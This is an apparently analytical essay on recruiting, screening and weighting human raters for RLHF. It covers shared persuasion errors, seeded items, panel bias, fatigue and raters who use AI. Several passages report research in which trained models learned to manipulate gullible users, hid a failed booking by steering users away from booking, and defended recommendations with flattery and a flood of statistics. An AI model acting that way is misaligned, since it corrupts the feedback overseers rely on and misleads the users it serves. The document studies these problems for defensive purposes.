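Suppose five raters label 100 two-choice items. All five label the same 70 correctly. On the other 30, the AI's response contains a convincing argument for the wrong answer. The three susceptible raters choose that answer every time, and the two resistant raters never do.

The majority is wrong on those 30 items. In the first step of Dawid and Skene's method, the susceptible raters therefore match the provisional answers on all 100 items and the resistant raters on only 70, although it is the resistant raters who are right on all 100. If the software caps accuracy at 99% to avoid infinite weights, each susceptible rater gets a weight of 4.6 and each resistant rater 0.85. Recalculating the answers with these weights produces the same wrong labels, so the process stops.

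The problem comes from the susceptible raters' shared mistakes, not their 70% accuracy. The table shows the average result if each of them still got 30 items wrong, but independently of the others.

| | Same 30 mistakes | Independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible raters' agreement with the majority | 100% | 73% |
| Resistant raters' agreement with the majority | 70% | 97% |
| Correct labels after reweighting | 70% | 100% |

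If the susceptible raters make mistakes independently, all three are wrong together on only about three items in 100. The method then estimates that the resistant raters are more accurate and corrects those items too. But if the mistakes are partly shared, the susceptible raters score higher than the resistant raters in the first round when all three fall for the same argument on more than 15 of the 100 items.

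Running the method again from a different starting point wouldn't solve the problem, because the wrong solution fits the data better. The wrong solution requires two raters to have made the same 30 mistakes, while the right one requires three, which is far less likely under the assumption that raters make mistakes independently.

The reversed weights can also mislabel items that a majority vote would have labeled correctly. If one susceptible and two resistant raters label a new item, the resistant raters win a simple vote. With the weights above, the susceptible rater outweighs them by 4.6 to 1.7.

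Screening raters by their agreement with others has the same fault. A company that dismissed anyone who agreed with colleagues less than 80% of the time would dismiss both resistant raters. The remaining three would agree on everything, and the project's quality statistics would look perfect. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns of a related harm in subjective work such as labelling hate speech, where adjusting annotators' weights to match the majority could push out minority perspectives.

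Consistency checks don't solve this either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests weighting raters by how consistently they answer when a question is repeated later, in different words or in a different order. But a rater who consistently falls for the same argument would keep full weight.

Huang and colleagues' method helps a little because it gives more weight to comparisons on which raters agree. If raters in the example couldn't choose a tie, the method would still adopt the 30 wrong labels, but each would count about 62% as much as a unanimous label. Their share of the total training weight would fall from 30% to 21%. But if all five raters fell for an argument, the wrong label would get full weight.

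Even a correct estimate of overall accuracy can understate the harm that shared mistakes do. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug study with a true effect of 1.0. Labels from the least accurate annotator, whose errors were random, gave an estimate of about 0.62. Labels from a more accurate annotator, who missed harmful side effects mainly among treated patients, gave 0.37. Weighting by accuracy would have given more weight to the annotator who distorted the result more.

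### Repairing the weights with seeded items

A developer can check whether raters share mistakes without knowing the correct answers. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) estimated the accuracy of four software classifiers using different groups of three. The estimates agreed when the classifiers' errors were nearly uncorrelated and conflicted when the correlations were large. In the five-rater example, a susceptible rater's estimated accuracy would be 100% in a group with two susceptible raters, but 70% in a group with one susceptible and two resistant raters. The conflict shows that some raters share mistakes, but not which raters are right.

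To find that out, the developer needs seeded items that contain persuasive arguments. On plain seeded items, all five raters in the example would score 100% and get equal weights, so the three susceptible raters would still outvote the other two. The developer should therefore score persuasive and plain items separately and use each set of scores to compute its own weights. The developer can see whether an ordinary response contains an argument, but not whether the argument supports the right answer. The persuasive items should therefore include arguments for both right and wrong answers, so that the developer can estimate each rater's H and F and weight approvals and rejections separately.

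Short tests make these estimates noisy. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated choosing among 31 workers with ten control questions each. A rater who got all ten right would have an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite log-odds weight, so their answers would outweigh everyone else's.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. Raykar and colleagues do this with a beta prior, which works as if each rater had already answered some extra items at the average accuracy. If a rater gets k of n items right, the average is m, and the prior is worth s extra items, the shrunken estimate is

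(k + s × m) / (n + s).

The right value of s depends on how much raters' true accuracies vary. If they have a mean of m and a standard deviation of σ, then s = m(1 − m) / σ² − 1. With a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, s is 23. The table applies this to a test with 20 persuasive items.

| Items right out of 20 | Raw accuracy | Raw weight | Shrunken accuracy | Shrunken weight |
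|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | −0.41 | 51% | 0.03 |
| 12 | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 16 | 80% | 1.39 | 69% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 100% | infinite | 79% | 1.30 |

Two resistant raters with perfect scores now have a combined weight of 2.6. Three susceptible raters who got eight items right have a combined weight of less than 0.1, so the resistant raters decide. As the developer collects more seeded answers, n grows and the average matters less. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) quotes a rule of thumb from research on tasks such as guessing prices, which is to use as many control questions as the square root of the number of labels. A rater who supplies 2,000 labels would answer about 45 control questions.

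Seeded answers can also give Dawid and Skene's method a better starting point. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to start the method when combining the labels of two language models. In the five-rater example, the method would settle on the right answers if it started with seeded scores of 70% for the susceptible raters and 95% for the resistant ones.

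Better estimates don't make the raters independent, though. Seven raters with a weight of 0.41 who all fall for the same argument would outvote the two resistant raters, because the formula counts one shared mistake seven times. The developer could limit how many susceptible raters label the same item, or give raters who usually make the same mistakes a single combined vote.

Another approach uses raters' expectations about one another. In surprisingly popular voting, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, but those who know the answer is no expect many others to get it wrong.

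Suppose three susceptible raters approve an output and predict 90% approval, while two resistant raters reject it and predict 70%. The average prediction is 82%, but only 60% approve, so the method selects the resistant raters' answer. This result depends on resistant raters realising that the output's argument will fool others, which is less likely when the argument is new to them.

### Keeping susceptible raters on purpose

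Some theoretical work supports using weaker raters even when better ones are available. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies software that is given each teacher's θ and selects which teacher to ask. A teacher who never makes mistakes always picks the better option, even if it is only slightly better, so the choices show which option is better but not by how much. A teacher with θ = 1 picks the better option 55% of the time when the gap in value between the options is 0.2 and 88% when it is 2, so asking the less reliable teacher can be more informative.

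This reasoning doesn't apply directly to persuasion. Barnett and colleagues assume that every teacher's θ is positive, which means that teachers choose the better option more often than not. When an argument persuades most susceptible raters to choose the wrong answer, their choices measure how convincing the argument is rather than how good the answer is.

That information could still serve as a warning. If susceptible raters approve an output that resistant raters reject, the output may be persuasive but wrong, and the developer could send it to a specialist. None of these papers proposes this, so the argument for it is based on reasoning, not experiments. Huang and colleagues reduce the influence of disputed comparisons instead of sending them to anyone. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* does suggest flagging items, but because raters answer them inconsistently.

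The table shows how well the warning might work with one resistant rater (A) and one susceptible rater (C), if the AI is right 80% of the time and the two raters judge independently.

| A's verdict | C's verdict | Share of all outputs | Share of these that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 53% | 5% |
| Approves | Rejects | 7% | 18% |
| Rejects | Approves | 33% | 34% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 7% | 67% |

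The outputs that only A rejects include more than half of all the wrong ones, but about two-thirds of the outputs in this group are correct. The gap between the raters is therefore a reason to check an output rather than reject it. It is also weaker evidence of a mistake than A's rejection when C's verdict is unknown, since 40% of all the outputs A rejects are wrong and C's approval makes an output slightly more likely to be correct. C's verdict mainly helps the developer decide which rejections to check. When both raters reject an output, it is probably wrong. When only A does, the output is either correct or wrong in a way that persuades people, and a specialist's time is better spent on these outputs.

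The two groups could disagree for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Resistant raters may be too strict, or the groups may have different knowledge or tastes. Noise in the ratings can also cause disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found slight preferences so unstable that it tested its models only on cases where someone had called one response "much better". A developer could likewise look only for strong disagreements and use several raters from each group.

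A direct test is to show the same output, without its supporting argument, to other susceptible raters. If most of them reject it, the argument probably caused the earlier approvals. If most approve it, the disagreement has another cause.

Approvals from susceptible raters should probably trigger checks but be left out of the reward model's training data. Otherwise the AI trained with that reward model could learn to manipulate these raters, as Williams and Carroll's models did with the few vulnerable users in their experiments.

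## What selection changes in the panel and in the model

A selection test can't show what will happen once the chosen raters start work. A panel that resists persuasion may hold different values from the people it left out, and the model in training adapts to whoever judges it. Raters also tire, learn to recognise test items or hand their work to a chatbot. A developer can detect most of these problems, but rarely from the agreement figures that rating projects usually track.

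### Questions of fact and questions of value

Some questions have a correct answer, such as whether 221 is prime, so a developer can justify leaving out raters who often get them wrong. But leaving people out changes whose opinion counts on questions without an answer of that kind, such as whether a chatbot should joke about religion. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers often fail to say which kind of judgement they want. The table adapts his account of what raters might be doing.

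| Purpose of the label | Suitable raters | Should raters agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the developer's own rules | People likely to judge as the developer would | Yes |
| Establish a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Yes |
| Find out what a community thinks | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Not necessarily |
| Decide how the system should behave | A random or representative sample | Not necessarily |

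A developer can justify excluding raters on grounds of accuracy only when the label is meant to establish a fact. In the last row, raters' judgements count because of whom they represent, so screening them for thinking style or distrust of AI weakens the reason for listening to them. Seeded items raise a similar problem on questions of value, where the "correct" answer is the developer's own and raters who fail may just disagree with the developer.

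A label such as "B is better" often mixes both kinds of question. Coyne recommends splitting rating work into dimensions and choosing raters for each. A developer could ask screened raters whether a response is accurate, then ask a representative panel which of the accurate responses it prefers.

AI can sway that second panel too, as the experiments on policy proposals showed. Excluding the people who are easiest to sway would bias the panel, so changing what every rater sees makes more sense. The developer could remove the model's argument for its own answer or add an argument for the other side.

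### How a screen changes the recorded values

Labels depend partly on who gives them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites work by Sap and colleagues in which raters' beliefs and identities influenced what they labelled as toxic language. Researchers have since built datasets to study such differences. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes over 2.5 million safety ratings that large, diverse groups of raters gave to 1,340 chatbot conversations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants include samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. A developer could use data like these to estimate how labels would change without certain raters.

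Suppose 60% of applicants belong to group X and 40% to group Y, and group Y scores half a standard deviation lower on the screen. If 30% of X pass, about 15% of Y will. Suppose also that 40% of X and 70% of Y prefer a cautious response to a frank one, and that within each group this preference is unrelated to passing. These numbers are invented because no study appears to have measured how pass rates on a test of AI persuasion differ between groups.

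| | Share from group Y | Prefer the cautious response |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40% | 52% |
| Panel, 30% of X pass | 25% | 47.5% |
| Panel, 10% of X pass | 20% | 46% |

The majority now prefers the frank response, although nobody changed their mind. Training then widens the difference. Under the idealised formula from earlier, with β = 3, a model that initially gave both responses equally often would give the cautious one 56% of the time if all applicants had rated it and 43% if only the first panel had.

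The simplest check is to record pass rates by group. With 250 applicants, a developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting the gap between pass rates of 30% and 15%. The developer could then weight each label from Y by 1.6 and each label from X by 0.8 to restore the original shares. But weighting works only if the people who passed hold the same views as others in their group. A screen for distrust of AI could easily make this untrue on a question such as whether chatbots should give medical advice.

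Equal pass rates across groups don't guarantee that the panel's values stay the same either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* tested the effect of removing inconsistent raters from a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so pass rates would probably have looked similar across groups.

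The harsher ratings might come partly from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The labels change either way, so a developer should also give some questions of value to people who never took the screen and compare the results. Detecting the difference between 52% and 47.5% would take about 1,900 judgements from each panel, or more if each person supplies many.

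If the panels do differ, the developer has to work out why. *DICES Dataset* acknowledges that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from careless rating and badly designed tasks. Including a question about factual accuracy can help. If the two panels disagree about a response's tone but agree about its accuracy, they more likely differ in values than in how carefully they rated.

### What a model learns from a selected panel

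Selection also changes which outputs are rewarded in training. Suppose a model starts out giving an honest answer, a wrong answer with flattery, and a wrong answer with invented statistics equally often. Unselected raters prefer each wrong answer to the honest one 60% of the time. The developer then uses a test that relies mostly on flattery to select raters. The new panel prefers the flattering answer to the honest one only 40% of the time, but still prefers the answer with invented statistics 57% of the time. The table shows what the model would produce after training with β = 3.

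| Response | Trained on unselected raters | Trained on selected raters |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 13% | 28% |
| Wrong, with flattery | 44% | 8% |
| Wrong, with invented statistics | 44% | 64% |

Selection more than doubles the share of honest answers. But the model also invents statistics more often, because flattery is no longer an effective alternative. This happens even though the selected raters are slightly better at resisting invented statistics. If the developer keeps testing raters only with flattery, the panel will seem to be doing well despite the invented statistics.

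A model that can tell raters apart could treat them differently, as the models in Williams and Carroll's 2024 simulations did. In one setting, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, acted as a therapist for users who were tempted by drug use, theft, or similar behavior. Each user had a short written background that suggested either gullibility or independence. Gullible users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior, while independent users preferred sound advice.

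The model learned from these backgrounds whom to encourage, even when they didn't mention gullibility, as long as something in them distinguished gullible users from the rest. When only 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language.

Two attempts to prevent such behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in a setting where a booking tool had failed, the filter stopped the model from lying that the booking had succeeded, and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

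These experiments are now old, and no real person took part. Shapira and colleagues' work on sycophancy and the GPT-4o update that flattered real users both concern agreement with users in general, so they are weak evidence that a deployed model would single out individual raters.

Paid raters who only read finished responses are also harder to target. As Williams and Carroll point out, the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response, so it can learn only what works on the panel as a whole. This protection weakens when raters write their own prompts or chat with the model, because their wording and objections may reveal how carefully they check its answers.

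Screening would then have to be very thorough. Suppose 10% of applicants are highly susceptible, and a test rejects 90% of them while passing half of everyone else. Highly susceptible people would still make up 2.2% of the panel, about the share that was enough in the simulations. If the developer also trains on thumbs-up ratings from the public, screening would not affect those.

The best check is a held-out panel of unscreened people whose labels the developer never uses for training. They judge the model's outputs on questions with known answers, from before and after each round of training. If they accept a larger share of wrong outputs after training and the selected panel does not, the model has probably become more persuasive to the public in ways the selected panel's results don't show. Detecting a rise in that share from 30% to 40% would take about 350 judgements of wrong outputs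 from each version of the model.

A held-out panel can miss targeting that affects very few people. To look for such targeting, the developer can send the model the same question several times, changing only the cues about the user, such as a remark that suggests dependence on the chatbot. The answers may reasonably differ in tone, but their facts and advice should not be worse for a user who seems easier to persuade.

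### Raters who question the model

People who are good at finding errors will often question a model if the task allows it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* examines what happened when professionals did so. Walsh summarises the paper for MIT Sloan in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Consultants from Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts and classified how the model defended its recommendations.

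When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and other supporting information. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. In response to further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users. Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations contained a similarly large volume of factual claims.

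Walsh puts the number of consultants in the study at 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. The smaller number may include only the consultants who tried to check the model's work.

Downes (2026), a commentator on education and technology, raises two stronger objections. The model dates from 2023, and the business case may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may sometimes have been defending a reasonable recommendation. Walsh also doesn't report how often consultants accepted a recommendation they should have rejected. The study is therefore good evidence of how one older model responded to questions, but much weaker evidence of how far those responses misled people.

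Newer models don't all respond the same way, since GPT-4.5 sometimes gave in to Jones and colleagues' participants and GPT-5 never did. A model may also abandon a correct answer out of sycophancy when someone challenges it. Raters therefore learn little from whether a model keeps its answer, and a developer who selects people for asking questions may expose them to more persuasion. If they then approve the response, their labels also train the model to argue back.

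Raters can avoid much of this by checking claims outside the conversation, as Walsh recommends for employees. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, which might make it harder for a model to change the subject. Walsh also recommends using other AI systems as judges, but these can be swayed too.

A developer can test how much questioning the model helps by using seeded items in live conversations and randomly assigning some raters to question the model and others to look up its claims. Comparing raters who chose to ask many questions with those who asked few would be misleading, because people ask more about answers that are hard to judge.

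### Tiredness and familiar test items

A rater who passes a test in the first week may do worse by the end of a long shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who sorted small photographs into ten categories, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then got much worse. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered, but still passed eight of ten attention checks. The second example shows that someone can pass most attention checks and still become less accurate. The researchers picked both people because their accuracy changed, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

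Tired raters may also start repeating the same answer. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in later batches. Runs of five or more became more common, mainly in the batches where agreement between the raters fell fastest.

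Longer runs could just mean that a batch contained more texts with the same sentiment. Side-by-side comparisons are a cleaner test if software randomizes which response appears on the left. A rater who judges the content should then choose left about half the time, regardless of the previous choice, so runs should average two choices. An average of three would mean that the rater repeats the previous side two-thirds of the time.

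Developers also need to track how often raters give each verdict. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two people marked which uses of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. The items came in random order, with 80 hidden repeats. One rater labeled 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was done on a different day. The repeats barely showed this shift, since only two of them changed to "annoying" and none changed back. Because the order was random, the change in the rater's standards affected every type of item about equally, so comparisons between types remained fairly reliable.

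Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could gradually change which responses raters favour. If the whole panel shares those conditions, the raters may all change in the same way, and the bias would not show up as disagreement. This is a hypothesis, and most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from moderating harmful content, not from comparing chatbot responses. A developer could test it by randomising the order of distressing and ordinary work.

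Drift may also make raters harder to persuade. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's deceptive arguments became less successful over time. *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders*, an earlier version of Liu and colleagues' paper, reports no such decline for human persuaders. Raters may therefore be learning to recognise an AI's style, in which case a new model could undo the improvement.

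They may also learn to recognise the seeded items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* describes workers flagging control questions that came from a small pool, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* cites research on collusion between raters. If 50 raters each completed 2,000 tasks, and one task in every 20 was seeded, there would be 5,000 seeded tasks, and each item in a pool of 200 would appear 25 times on average.

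A developer can measure the effect by writing a large set of items at once and randomly holding some back. If raters later score 90% on the items already in use and 70% on the ones held back, the difference probably comes from memory or shared answers, so the 70% is the more reliable score.

### Raters who use AI themselves

Selecting people for their own judgement is pointless if they ask a chatbot to judge for them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers about AI use in written answers. Of 100 who had collected such answers from online workers, 44 had noticed some that came from AI. Among researchers with more than five years of experience, 60% had, so the less experienced may have missed some cases. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of workers use AI to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants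 on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using it for open-ended questions.

These figures may not apply to preference labels, which take only a click. Raters might use AI less for these, since pasting two long responses into a chatbot could be more trouble than choosing one at random. But AI use would be harder to notice, because the researchers in the survey mostly relied on writing style and unusually fast answers, and a preference label contains no writing. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably detect AI assistance even in written answers.

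A developer could get some evidence of whether a rater copies a chatbot by seeding the task with 20 items that popular chatbots get wrong but most people get right. A rater with 80% accuracy who works alone would choose the chatbots' answer about four times, while one who copies a chatbot would choose it nearly every time. The items should not contain arguments that also persuade people, since an honest rater might then make the same mistakes. Even a very high match is a reason to talk to the rater but doesn't prove cheating, because the rater may share a misconception with the chatbot.

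Audits of ordinary work catch problems that seeded items miss, such as raters who use AI but stop when they recognise a test. The developer takes a random sample of finished labels and has specialists establish the correct answers without seeing the raters' choices or the model's arguments. With 200 audited labels and accuracy near 80%, the estimated accuracy would be within about 5.5 percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would require about 1,100 labels from each of the two periods compared, so small projects will notice only large declines.

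### Faults that unselected panels share

A developer might reply, largely correctly, that ordinary panels have many of the same faults. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models agree most with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Unselected raters also tire and use chatbots. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that inconsistency was typical rather than limited to a few bad raters. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

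An unselected panel is therefore not an ideal standard, but a screen can make its faults worse. If group Y made up 25% of applicants in the earlier example instead of 40%, the same screen would reduce its share of the panel to about 15%. Recruiting more applicants from Y before screening would raise the group's share of the panel, though the people who passed might still be unrepresentative of their group.

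The same comparison can favour selection. In the example with flattery and invented statistics, the selected panel produced a model that gave more than twice as many honest answers. A developer should therefore run a small unselected panel alongside the selected one, with the same seeded items and audits, and count a problem against selection only if it is worse in the selected panel. For questions of fact, somewhat less variety may be acceptable in exchange for fewer wrong labels. For questions of value, the developer can keep the unselected panel.
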